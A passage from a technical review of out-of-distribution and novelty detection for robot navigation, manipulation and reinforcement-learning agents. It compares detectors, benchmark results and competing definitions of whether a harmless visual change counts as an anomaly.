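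For the drone, the predictor receives the four most recent depth images, at a rate of 20 per second. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so a useful alarm must come at least ten images before a crash. PAC-Bayes theory again provides an upper limit, here on the share of trials in which the predictor is wrong. With obstacles placed at random, the limit was 12.8 percent and the error rate in simulation was 10.1 percent. When some obstacles were hidden behind others from the drone's starting position, the limit was 15.4 percent and the error rate was 12.5 percent.

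The researchers also tested the predictor on real robots, including an arm that picks up mugs. After stopping a drone flight, they repeated it without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The table includes two of the three grasping policies they tested.

| Task | Trials | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
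| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Mugs, most successful policy | 30 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mugs, less successful policy | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The predictor missed no crashes, but the sample is small. With hidden obstacles, only six of the 15 flights would have been safe, and the predictor stopped two of those six.

The mug experiment is closer to the original requirement about colour, because the camera recorded colour as well as depth and the simulated mugs had random colours. The predictor could therefore learn whether a mug's colour affected the grasp. Its guarantee covers new mugs and arrangements drawn from the training distribution, but not lasting changes that were absent from training, which Farid and colleagues leave to future work.

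The predictor might also fail in a new place where the policy still works. It is a separate network trained on images, so new lighting could cause false alarms or missed failures even if it didn't affect the policy's grasps. The cost tests would not detect this problem because they monitor only the policy's performance.

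## Detectors built into navigation and manipulation policies

The cost tests don't flag harmless changes, but only because they flag nothing until a robot performs badly. More recent robotics research tries to detect trouble earlier, from the policy's own features. If training makes those features keep what the task requires and discard the rest, a detector that reads them might flag a blocked corridor but not a new carpet.

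Most policies in this research learn by imitation instead of from rewards. They copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, often made by a person steering the robot. The recordings usually show only successes, so a detector has no failures to learn from.

### An information bottleneck in a navigation policy

*Fare* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) presented a method for retraining a navigation policy so that it also detects unfamiliar situations. A later version of the paper calls the method InFeR. In the original policy, a decoder turns the encoder's features into a target speed and direction. InFeR limits how much information the encoder can pass to the decoder.

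For each image o, the encoder produces a normal distribution q(z given o) over the features z, with a mean and a spread for every feature. The decoder then has to predict the demonstrator's action a from features drawn from this distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(a given z)] − β KL[q(z given o) ‖ N(0, I)].

The first term rewards correct actions. The second penalises information about the image, and is zero only if the features follow the same standard normal distribution whatever the image shows. A decoder given such features couldn't distinguish a left bend from a right one. Training therefore favours an encoder that passes on the shape of the path but not the colour of the walls.

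After training, the same divergence becomes the novelty score. For one feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A feature that carries no information has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 0. A feature that indicates a bend in the path might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and so score 0.82. If a strange image pushes that mean to 4, the score rises to 8.32. Unlike the KL detector of Zollicoffer and colleagues, this detector needs no world model.

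The penalty applies only to the demonstration images, so training doesn't determine how the encoder will respond to a carpet pattern that doesn't appear in them. Such a pattern could push the features far from their usual values even if the robot would still steer correctly.

### Calibrating the threshold

InFeR sets its threshold with conformal prediction, using demonstrations held out of training:

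1. Cut the demonstrations into segments of equal length and divide the segments into two groups.
2. In one group, calculate the average novelty score μₜ at each step t.
3. For each segment in the other group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds μₜ at any step.
4. Choose a margin w that only a share α of these amounts exceeds.
5. During use, raise an alarm when the score is above μₜ + w.

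The paper reverses the subtraction in step 3, presumably by mistake, since the printed version would measure how far the scores fall below the average. In an invented example, the average scores at three steps are 2, 3 and 2, and w is 1.2. The limits are then 3.2, 4.2 and 3.2, so a score of 4 triggers an alarm at the first and last steps but not at the middle one.

If new segments resemble the held-out ones, at most a fraction of about α will cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues argue that this condition holds because the segments don't overlap and the method scores each one separately. But segments from the same drive can share a corridor and its lighting, so segments from a new building may differ from all of them. In that case the guarantee doesn't apply, even if the change of scenery is harmless.

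### Blocked paths, furniture and floor textures

Wang and colleagues trained InFeR and several other detectors on 30 hours of demonstrations in which a robot followed paths indoors and outdoors. They then recorded 180 ten-second test drives with Spot, a four-legged robot. Half were normal. In the other half, after eight seconds, either the camera images turned black, an obstacle blocked the path, or a moving obstacle appeared close to the robot.

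| Detector | What it uses as a novelty score |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow (density) | How improbable the image is, given the training images |
| Random network distillation (one-class) | Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network |
| Autoencoder and VAE-R (reconstruction) | Difference between the image and its reconstruction |
| VAE-KL | KL divergence of the features, in the same network as VAE-R |
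| InFeR-INet | KL divergence of features trained to predict actions |
| InFeR-DEC | The same, with features that build up over several images |

InFeR-DEC had the best results by a clear margin, with relatively few false alarms. The two reconstruction detectors did poorly and tended to miss blocked paths with few visual features, probably because plain surfaces are easy to reconstruct. VAE-R also raised false alarms at fine textures, which are hard to reconstruct but don't affect the route.

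InFeR-DEC was sensitive to chairs and tables and raised an alarm too early, before the labelled failure began. Responding to furniture is still more reasonable than responding to floor patterns, because furniture is at least relevant to navigation.

The comparison doesn't show that learning from actions made detection more task-relevant. VAE-KL learned only to compress and reconstruct images, and Wang and colleagues found that adding actions had little effect on detection, though it did help locate the cause of an alarm. Changing the score had a larger effect on detection, as VAE-KL did much better than VAE-R with the same weights.

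InFeR uses Grad-CAM to locate what set off an alarm. Grad-CAM estimates how strongly each region of the image contributed to the score and displays the result as a heat map. InFeR-DEC highlighted a person's leg and a closed door, while VAE-KL highlighted textures on the floor. Such a map could show an operator whether the cause was a person or a poster.

This test comes closest in this group to including harmless visual changes. Every drive was in an area absent from training, and half were in new kinds of offices and gardens. If the normal drives divide in the same way, 45 of them had unfamiliar scenery but nothing wrong. A detector that raised an alarm at every new room would have done badly. But the results don't separate familiar-looking places from unfamiliar ones. The scenery also varied along with the route, and the study didn't test a change in appearance alone, for example by recolouring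 a corridor and sending the robot through it again.

Wang and colleagues then let the robot respond to its alarms by turning away from the highlighted region, retracing its steps or, after several failed attempts, asking for help. They compared this with a version that chose its recovery actions at random. Each figure below covers ten trials.

| Situation | Detected | Handled, using the heat map | Handled, random actions |
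|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Obstructed path with a way out | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Sudden moving obstacle | 90% | 80% | 50% |

These trials all contain a real problem, so they cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate. The robot also completed a 300-metre route through an indoor plaza and a park without human help, which suggests that false alarms were not frequent enough to stop it. A robot that responds to an alarm by turning or stepping back can tolerate more false alarms than one that shuts down each time.

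### An estimate of progress that should stall

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The model takes camera images, joint readings and a written instruction and produces movements. It combines a pretrained vision and language network with a smaller network that generates actions. The researchers tested whether they could estimate from its internal activations how much of the task remained.

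For a successful demonstration of T steps, they define the remaining share at step t as

τ = 1 − t/T,

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, learns to estimate this number. On ordinary runs it was accurate, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. A similar probe on the raw observations failed completely outside its training data, so the model's processing evidently makes progress easier to read.

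The detector compares the probe's estimate with a schedule. If E[T] is the usual duration of the task, the novelty score is

V(t) = estimated τ − (1 − t/E[T]).

When the policy cannot handle a situation, it should stop making progress on the task. The estimated progress then stalls while the progress expected by that time keeps rising, so V grows. The method needs no examples of failures, only successful runs and the usual duration.

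Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps and the alarm threshold is 0.25. If a robot gets stuck at step 50, its estimate of the fraction of the task remaining stays at 0.5. By step 75 only 0.25 should remain, so V reaches the threshold 25 steps after the robot got stuck. A robot that works steadily but needs 150 steps also has half the task left at step 75. It gets the same score and triggers an alarm at the same step, so the detector can't distinguish it from the stuck robot at that point.

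The schedule also continues to fall after the usual finishing time. At step 200 in this example, 1 − t/E[T] equals −1, so V is at least 1 for any estimate between 0 and 1. A run that lasts until the time limit would therefore get a high score even if the probe's estimates were uninformative. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their detector with a clock that flags overdue runs, so it is unclear how much the probe adds late in an episode.

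Some failures cause no stall. When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to a peach, the policy still reached for the original object in all ten runs. The probe used for detection gave almost the same estimates under the new instruction, so a robot that smoothly picked up the wrong fruit would appear to be making normal progress. A different probe, trained on swapped instructions, responded to them, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33.

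The policy may not use the progress signal. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the activations to make the task look 20 percent further along, but the actions did not move towards those of the later stage. They tested only one direction, one layer and one shift size, so other shifts might have worked. Still, a detector that reads a policy's activations can pick up information that does not determine the policy's actions.

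### Noise, colour shift, blur and occlusion

Bhardwaj and colleagues collected 300 normal runs in simulation, 50 for each of six tasks such as placing a fruit on a plate or a flower in a vase. In another 3,600 runs, they altered the images in one of four ways, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They collected 50 runs for each combination of task, alteration and starting point. The policy continued to act on the altered images until the episode ended.

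The table compares the progress detector with SAFE-MLP, a small network trained on labelled examples of normal and altered runs. SAFE-MLP's scores are for alterations that were not among those examples. The AUC for planning steps uses the score at each moment when the policy plans new movements, and the AUC for whole runs uses the highest score in each run.

| Alteration | Setting | Progress, planning steps | SAFE-MLP, planning steps | Progress, whole runs | SAFE-MLP, whole runs |
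|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 25.5 out of 255 | 0.938 | 0.862 | 0.963 | 0.879 |
| Colour shift | Hue moves by up to 108 degrees | 0.750 | 0.811 | 0.950 | 0.854 |
| Blur | Gaussian, standard deviation 6 pixels | 0.994 | 0.846 | 0.977 | 0.908 |
| Occlusion | Three black squares, up to 12% of the image | 0.802 | 0.858 | 0.948 | 0.934 |

For whole runs, the progress detector had the higher AUC under all four alterations, although it was trained without altered images. For single planning steps, it did worse than SAFE-MLP under colour shift and occlusion.

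In a separate test, the researchers trained the detectors on three of the tasks and evaluated them on all six.

| Detector | Planning steps, training tasks | Planning steps, other tasks | Whole runs, training tasks | Whole runs, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.719 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
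| SAFE-MLP | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.917 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.827 | 0.849 | 0.836 | 0.838 |

The other tasks were new only to the detectors, since π0.5 had trained on all six. SAFE-MLP did best on them, helped by its labelled examples. Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on single steps of the training tasks but much worse on whole runs, perhaps because one odd moment is enough to give a normal run a high score. Taking the highest value over a run suits the progress score better, because that score tends to grow as a run falls behind schedule.

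All these AUCs measure how well the detectors separate altered runs from normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues labelled every altered run as anomalous because they had altered it. They describe the detector as flagging failures, but they report no success rates under the four alterations, so it is unclear how many of the altered runs failed.

This matters most for colour shift and occlusion. The paper's explanation for the lower scores at single steps is that these alterations leave enough of the scene visible for the policy to keep making plausible, useful movements. In that case, some of the low novelty scores could be correct by the standard of task-driven detection. Suppose half of the colour-shifted steps came from runs in which the robot coped. A perfect detector of damage would give those steps the same range of scores as normal ones, and its AUC would be

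0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75,

the same as the reported figure. A mediocre detector could also reach 0.75 if every colour-shifted run failed. The simulator can check whether the robot completed its task, so recording success in the same 3,600 runs would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

Here too, the colour shift may change more than appearance. A 108-degree shift turns red almost into green, and some instructions ask for a particular fruit or drink. If the robot has to tell two objects apart by colour, the altered image could mislead it even though every shape is still visible.

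### Comparing real and imagined states

In *Dreaming the Unseen*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a world model into a policy for a robot arm. Their Dream Diffusion Policy produces movements by refining random numbers step by step. It shares an encoder with the world model, which predicts the next features from the robot's planned actions. The novelty score is the squared distance between the predicted features and those of the real observation.

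After an alarm, the policy acts on the world model's predictions instead of its observations. A separate tracker locates any object that has moved, and the robot shifts its hand by the same distance. The policy can then continue as if the object were still in its usual place.

In Hu and colleagues' main simulation test, which covered ten tabletop tasks, the policy succeeded in 73.8 percent of runs after an object had moved, compared with 23.9 percent for a policy that had the tracker but no world model. This result does not measure detection, because they bypassed the detector and told the policy when to switch.

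The paper tested its detector on a real robot arm that pressed a button, poured tea and stacked blocks. The detector's score rose above the threshold when someone moved an object or blocked the camera with a hand. With moved objects, the full system succeeded in 83.3 percent of 30 trials and the policy without a world model in 3.3 percent, so the change harmed the simpler policy. The thresholds differed by a factor of six between tasks, and the paper gives no false-positive rate.

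None of these tests includes a harmless visual change. The policy also receives 3D points from a depth camera and the position of its hand, so it isn't strictly an image-based agent. New paint or lighting might barely affect its input.

One simulated task still raises the question of relevance. The robot has to pull a mug away from a coffee machine, and the experimenters move both. Once the robot has brought the mug back to its usual area, only the machine is out of place. Hu and colleagues expect the novelty score to still be high, so they keep the policy on its imagined states until the end. They don't test whether the displaced machine would have spoiled the last movement.

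In the study's tests on the real arm in normal conditions, the policy succeeded in 90 percent of trials when it used its camera and 76.7 percent when it relied on imagined states after the first few movements. A false alarm that switched the policy to imagined states might therefore lower its success rate by up to about 13 percentage points in these tasks.

### Attention to the objects that matter

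In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) measured how well a policy performs when only the visual scene changes, a measurement the detector studies mostly leave out. They trained policies on ten simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each, then changed the lighting or the texture of the table.

Each policy used a frozen encoder pretrained on large collections of images or video. Such encoders capture everything in a scene, including objects the robot doesn't need. Attentive feature aggregation (AFA) adds a small trainable layer that weights each part of the image before the information reaches the policy. The layer computes these weights, which sum to 1, by comparing the local features with a learned query.

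The researchers measured how much of the attention weight fell on the robot and the objects it had to handle. Across policies based on seven encoders, with and without AFA, this share had a correlation of 0.81 with success under the visual changes. The entropy of the weights, which is high when attention is spread widely, had a correlation of −0.87 with success. AFA both focuses attention and improves success, so part of each correlation could come from the difference between policies with and without it.

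These measures predict which policies will be robust, so they could help an engineer choose between policies. They don't identify which images will cause trouble, because Tsagkas and colleagues calculated one value per policy from the unchanged demonstrations. A detector could recalculate the share at every step and raise an alarm when attention moves away from the task. It would need to know which objects matter, and it could miss cases where the policy attends to the right object but misjudges its position. Tsagkas and colleagues didn't test such a detector.

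The paper's real-robot results would be a good basis for testing a detector. An arm had to put a small box into a tin, and the researchers added as many as seven everyday objects that were irrelevant to the task. Each run earned half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it.

| Policy | No added objects | Added objects |
|---|---|---|
| Without AFA | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| With AFA | 85.0% | 75.0% |

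The same kind of clutter ruined the policy without AFA and did limited damage to the one with it, so by the standard of task-driven detection, an alarm is clearly right for the first and much harder to justify for the second. Because both policies use the same frozen encoder, even a detector that uses the encoder's features couldn't distinguish the two cases. A detector would have to use the attention weights or something computed later in the policy.

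## Should a harmless visual change count as an anomaly?

Researchers disagree about what counts as an anomaly, and therefore about whether a detector that flags added clutter or new paint has made a mistake. Some count any lasting change, because nobody can know beforehand which changes matter. Others count only changes that make the agent perform worse. Still others count every input on which the trained network can't be trusted, even if nothing in the environment has changed.

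### Any lasting change

Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelty most broadly, counting any lasting change that training did not prepare the agent for. They object to using falling reward as a criterion because it comes late and may point to the wrong cause.

Nasvytis and colleagues take a similar position. They distinguish sensory anomalies, which change only the observations, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function, and they think a good detector should ideally catch both. "Generalized out-of-distribution detection" means detecting either kind. A self-driving car in a heavy hailstorm encounters both at once, because the ice disturbs its camera images and makes the road slippery.

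Other researchers have adopted these terms. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the sensory example is an agent trained by day that has to work at night, and the semantic one is a change in the friction of a car's tyres.

Nasvytis and colleagues grade noise as light, medium or strong by how much it lowers the agent's average reward. In Acrobot, one of their control tasks, adding noise to the state tended to raise the reward, so they left that combination out. The Pong benchmark kept only versions on which the agent failed. Both tests therefore selected changes partly by whether they harmed the agent, although harm isn't part of the definition of an anomaly.

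### Novelty in the world, the image and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate changes in the world from changes in what the agent receives. A world state w′ is a world novelty if

min D(w, w′) > δ,

where the minimum runs over all earlier world states w, D measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, and δ is a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same condition with a measure that compares what the agent observes. An agent novelty is an input that the agent itself treats as new.

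The world can change without changing what the agent observes, and vice versa. Difficulty 1 in Freeway is an "imperceptible" novelty until the chicken hits a car, because the images are the same as at difficulty 0. A "faux" novelty is a new observation of a world that hasn't changed. HackAtari can produce either a world novelty or a faux one with the same black cars. Overwriting the console's memory to make the cars black changes the world state, if that state includes the memory, while swapping colours in the finished image changes only what the agent receives. The agent gets the same images either way, so it can't tell which edit produced them.

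Boult and colleagues then add regret, the extra loss from an action compared with the best one. World regret accounts for the full state, while observation regret can instead compare the agent with the best agent that has the same observations. A novelty is "managed" if it causes almost no regret, and a "nuisance" if its world regret and observation regret differ significantly.

The term "nuisance novelty" is misleading, because such a novelty can be dangerous. Suppose the cars in Freeway are invisible and an agent plays as well as the images allow. Its observation regret is low, but its world regret is high, since a player who knew where the cars were would avoid them. The invisible cars are therefore a nuisance novelty. If the cars were black instead and the agent handled them perfectly, they would be a managed novelty.

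*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) uses the term in a sense closer to its everyday meaning. In its example, a program that labels people's activities wrongly reports a new activity when someone dances in a shirt of an unfamiliar colour. The shirt doesn't matter to the task, so world regret is low, but the program's own regret is high because it treats the colour as important. A detector that flags harmless black cars makes the same kind of mistake if its task is to find changes that matter.

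Boult and colleagues allow that a visible difference may not be a novelty. Their measure D depends on the task and can be zero for two states that differ only in irrelevant ways. But they warn against deciding in advance what is irrelevant, because a new state may affect the task unpredictably.

They support this warning with CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent simulates both pushes and picks the better one, and they left its simulation unchanged when they altered the real physics. They were surprised that changing gravity or the strength of the push over a wide range did not affect its performance. A steady sideways force on the cart did affect it. The dissimilarity measure, which is a prediction error, rose with both the strength of the push and the sideways force. So it detected both changes, but a high value didn't show that the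 agent was performing worse.

### Only changes that do harm

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, count only semantic perturbations as anomalies, and these must change the transition function. They treat noise in the observations as a separate problem that ordinary methods for sensor noise can handle. That is plausible for camera static, but not for invisible cars, because the image then looks like a clean picture of an empty road.

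A changed rule isn't enough to justify an alarm either. Haider and colleagues expect a detector to raise an alarm when a perturbation is severe enough to hurt the policy's performance, but not when it is minor and any policy should perform as before. Their tests include minor disturbances that changed the average reward by at most 1 percent in four simulated control tasks. One of the detectors they compared had AUCs between 0.23 and 0.48 on these disturbances. This means that it did not score harmless changes higher than normal operation, although AUCs this low would be a poor result in most tests.

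*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) criticises this approach for missing unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, such as the back of the door in the MiniGrid maze.

Farid and colleagues drop the condition about rules. Their cost tests check for a higher expected cost, whether it comes from a new colour, missing information or different physics.

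Researchers in image classification have similarly disagreed about "covariate shift", a change in how images look that leaves their correct labels the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes three conventions. One counts all shifted images as abnormal, and another counts them all as normal. Under the third, called failure detection, an image is normal only if the classifier labels it correctly.

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that harmless visual changes should count as normal, because the point of machine learning is to handle more than the training examples. Their full-spectrum test requires a detector to accept familiar classes in an unfamiliar style and reject unfamiliar classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a later benchmark that includes this test, gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

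In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the standard test, a detector must separate new MNIST digits from images of other things, such as letters or clothes. The full-spectrum version adds digits from two other collections, one of them photographs of house numbers, and the detector must accept these too. The table gives AUCs for MSP, which uses the classifier's highest probability as its score, and for SEM, a score that Yang and colleagues designed for the full-spectrum test.

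| Detector | Letters, standard | Letters, full-spectrum | Clothes, standard | Clothes, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.888 | 0.325 | 0.994 | 0.397 |
| SEM | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.950 | 0.802 |

MSP fell below 0.5 in the full-spectrum test, so it tended to rate digits in a new style as more anomalous than letters or clothes. The size of the drop depends on the mix of images, since the two extra collections supply 78 percent of the digits in that test. Still, MSP's high scores in the standard test must have come largely from differences in appearance. Yang and colleagues found that a score based only on visual style performed almost perfectly in the standard test.

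SEM tries to remove style from the score:

SEM = log [p(x) / p(xₙ)].

Here x stands for features from the network's last layers, which reflect both content and style, and xₙ for averages and standard deviations from its first layer, which mostly reflect style. If content and style vary independently, dividing by p(xₙ) leaves only the content. That assumption would often fail for an agent. In Frostbite, for example, colour shows which ice the player has already used, so a score that cancelled colour would discard that information.

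### Whether this network can be trusted

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, judge an input by the network that receives it. If f(x) is the network's answer for input x and c(x) is the correct answer, the network's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = c(x)}.

A perfect monitor accepts all inputs within its network's scope and rejects all others. Different networks have different scopes, so the same image can be an anomaly for one network and not for another.

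They illustrate the difference from novelty detection by brightening photographs for a classifier with ten categories. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, is the share of alarms that would coincide with a classifier error if a detector flagged every image at that brightness level.

| Brightness factor | Correct answers | Alarms that coincide with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | 6.3% |
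| 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% |

At factor 2, the detector would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. No brightness level marks an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues call needless rejections a loss of availability, meaning the system is less often ready to do its job.

The classifier's errors on the original photographs are a safety problem, because a detector of changes should accept unchanged images and so lets these errors through. Guérin and colleagues measured this by simulating a detector that always correctly identified whether an image came from the training distribution. They used two network designs and 27 sets of new or altered images. Even when the new images belonged to classes absent from training, this ideal detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors. It missed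 more when the images were blurred, pixelated or changed in brightness.

Guérin and colleagues' definition therefore differs from Farid and colleagues', although both depend on the policy. If an agent walks into an ordinary car in unchanged Freeway, Guérin and colleagues' perfect monitor should reject that frame. The cost tests should not raise an alarm, because the agent's usual cost already includes such accidents.

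The definition needs some adjustment for agents. A photograph has one correct label, but Haider and colleagues point out that several policies can be equally good. A frame could count as outside an agent's scope if the chosen action's expected future reward is lower than the best available action's by more than a set amount. In Freeway, pressing "up" would then be an error in front of an oncoming car but not on a clear lane.

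### Black, invisible and frozen cars

The next table applies the definitions to the three Freeway edits. Where the answer depends on the agent, the table uses the scores Blüml and colleagues reported.

| What counts as an anomaly | Black cars | Invisible cars | Frozen cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting change in observations or behaviour (Zollicoffer and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state too dissimilar from all earlier ones (Boult and colleagues) | Yes, if the measure includes colour | Yes, if the measure includes visibility | Yes, if the measure includes movement |
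| A sensory or semantic anomaly (Nasvytis and colleagues) | Yes, sensory | Yes, sensory | Yes, semantic |
| A severe change to the transition function (Haider and colleagues) | No | No | Yes for C51, no for IMPALA |
| Content from a class absent from training (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| A higher expected cost for this policy (Farid and colleagues) | Yes for DQN, no for a policy that ignores colour | Yes, unless the policy ignores traffic | Yes for C51, no for IMPALA |
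| An input on which this network is wrong (Guérin and colleagues) | Only in frames where the paint leads to a bad action | Only in frames where an unseen car makes the action bad | Only in frames where the agent waits needlessly |

None of the three edits counts as an anomaly under the full-spectrum definition, because none adds a new kind of object. That definition works for classifiers, which only have to name what is in the picture, but an agent also has to know where things are and how they move. Haider and colleagues' definition covers movement, but it still doesn't count the invisible cars as an anomaly, even though the agent needs to see them.

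For the black-car edit, three of the definitions require or allow an alarm regardless of the agent, two rule it out, and for two the answer depends on the agent's policy. All three detectors tested by Zollicoffer and colleagues achieved an AUC of at least 0.99 on this edit, which is therefore excellent under some definitions and a serious fault under others.

### The cost of needless alarms

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 robot deployments, 900 take place in unchanged surroundings, 90 involve a harmless change and 10 a harmful one. The detector catches every change and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the unchanged deployments. The operator therefore receives 109 alarms: 90 for harmless changes, 10 for harmful changes and 9 for no change.

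| Standard | Correct alarms | Needless alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lasting change counts | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| Only harmful changes count | 10 | 99 | 9% |

Both rows describe the same detector. A researcher who counts every change as an anomaly would publish a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while the operator would find only 10 of the 109 alarms useful. Better engineering can reduce the nine false alarms in unchanged surroundings, but the other 90 result from defining harmless changes as anomalies.

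Whether this is too many depends on how much harm a missed change does. Suppose another detector raises an alarm for only 10 of the 90 harmless changes but misses two of the 10 harmful ones. It raises 27 alarms in total, 19 of them needless. That is 80 fewer needless alarms than the first detector raises, but two more missed harmful changes, so the second detector is better only if a missed change is less bad than 40 needless alarms. If each alarm takes an operator ten minutes, 40 alarms take less than seven hours. For a robot that could injure someone, the more sensitive detector would be easy to justify, as long as the operator kept responding to its alarms.

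The 90 alarms may also take less work than 90 unrelated ones, which would each need a separate investigation. If 90 warehouses repaint their shelves in the same new colour, an operator can investigate once and tell the detector to accept the colour.

A false alarm rate of 1 percent per deployment is much harder to achieve than 1 percent per step. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that their KL detector raised false alarms on at most 1 percent of steps in each unchanged Atari game, while RIQN did so on 17 to 43 percent. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a deployment of 500 steps would have a 99 percent chance of at least one. The KL detector's true rate per step may be far below 1 percent, but we can't tell from the published figure whether it is low enough to keep the rate per deployment to 1 percent.

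### When a harmless change is a warning

A change that is harmless by itself may come before a harmful one, as with the patterned cloth in Hansen and colleagues' experiment. In the hailstorm, ice can cloud the camera before the car reaches a slippery bend.

This argument depends on how often such warnings are followed by harm. Suppose 9 of the 90 harmless changes in the example lead to trouble later. The useful alarms then rise from 10 to 19, or 17 percent of all alarms. But if 10 percent of unchanged deployments also run into trouble later, the harmless changes gave no warning, and the operator would have done as well by checking deployments at random. A hailstorm makes roads slippery, but new paint on a wall usually has no physical connection with anything that affects the robot.

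A stronger argument for reporting harmless changes is that the agent can't tell in time that they are harmless. Boult and colleagues point out that the risk of something unknown becomes clear only afterwards, when it is possible to calculate the regret. Recolouring the cars in a simulator can show in advance whether black paint harms a policy, but only if someone thinks to test black paint. The CartPole results also suggest that people's guesses about which changes matter can be wrong.

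But even a detector of "any change" depends on a judgement about which changes matter. Guérin and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be familiar. Almost every new camera image differs from them in some pixel, so the detector needs a measure of difference and a threshold, and both make it more sensitive to some changes than others. For example, a designer who averages the difference over all pixels in effect treats a large wall as more relevant than a small obstacle.

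### Reporting novelty and risk separately

A compromise would be to report two signals, one indicating that the scene looks new and the other that the agent may fail. An operator could then respond differently to each combination.

| | Failure seems unlikely | Failure seems likely |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | Carry on | Slow down or hand over control |
| New scene | Carry on carefully and list the change for later inspection | Stop and call an operator |

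In the example with 1,000 deployments, suppose the failure signal responds to 9 of the 10 harmful changes, 9 of the 90 harmless ones and 9 of the 900 unchanged deployments. The operator gets 27 urgent calls, a third of them justified. The harmful change that the failure signal missed is still on the list for inspection because the novelty signal detected it, whereas a failure alarm alone would not have flagged it.

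McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, built something close to the failure signal. They wanted a robot car to ignore a wall or ceiling in a new colour but become uncertain at an unfamiliar traffic cone. Their method has four steps:

1. Compress the camera image into a short code with a network trained on familiar scenes, which gives a range of possible codes.
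2. Draw several codes from this range and generate a familiar-looking image from each.
3. Predict from each generated image, and from the planned steering, how long it will be until the car collides with something.
4. Call for human help if μ − βσ is less than two seconds, where μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation and β sets how cautious the car is.

A black ceiling might lead to generated images with white and grey ceilings, but the predicted collision times would agree, so their spread, σ, would stay small. A cone might become a box in one image and empty floor in another, so the predicted times would differ and σ would grow. With β = 2 and an average predicted time of five seconds, the car carries on if σ is 1, because 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, and calls for help if σ is 2, because 5 − 2 × 2 = 1.

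McAllister and colleagues trained the system on recordings from a remote-controlled car in one building and tested it on 29,138 short recordings from another building, which had different floors, walls and corridor widths. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The novelty score measures how improbable an image is, given the training images.

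| Rule for calling a human | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 23.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| One collision predictor | 85.3 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| One predictor plus novelty score | 81.3 | 35.5 | 7.6 |
| One predictor with generated images | 87.5 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| Several predictors | 89.6 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Several predictors with generated images | 91.4 | 76.6 | 64.0 |

The novelty score did worse than chance, since calling for help at random half the time should prevent about half the crashes. One possible reason is that a car about to hit something often has a plain wall in view, and plain surfaces are easy for such a network to model. Wang and colleagues' reconstruction detectors probably missed blocked paths for a similar reason.

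Adding the novelty score to the collision predictor also made the predictor much worse. This is evidence against merging the two signals into one number, at least when the novelty score is this poor. McAllister and colleagues found that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably, so the score barely detected novelty. The result is weaker evidence about how useful a good novelty score would be if an operator received it separately.

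The generated images helped only a little, and at 90 percent autonomy the ensemble did slightly better without them. Most of its advantage over the novelty score came from predicting collisions.

The Freeway edits suggest why a failure signal of this kind isn't enough by itself. McAllister and colleagues' method might handle black cars by generating cars in ordinary colours and predicting collisions correctly. If the cars were invisible, it would probably generate an empty road every time, and every prediction would be that crossing was safe. Zollicoffer and colleagues' world model has a memory of where the cars were, and its surprise score separated invisible cars from normal play almost perfectly. A novelty signal can therefore catch a change that removes information when a failure signal based on single images would miss it.

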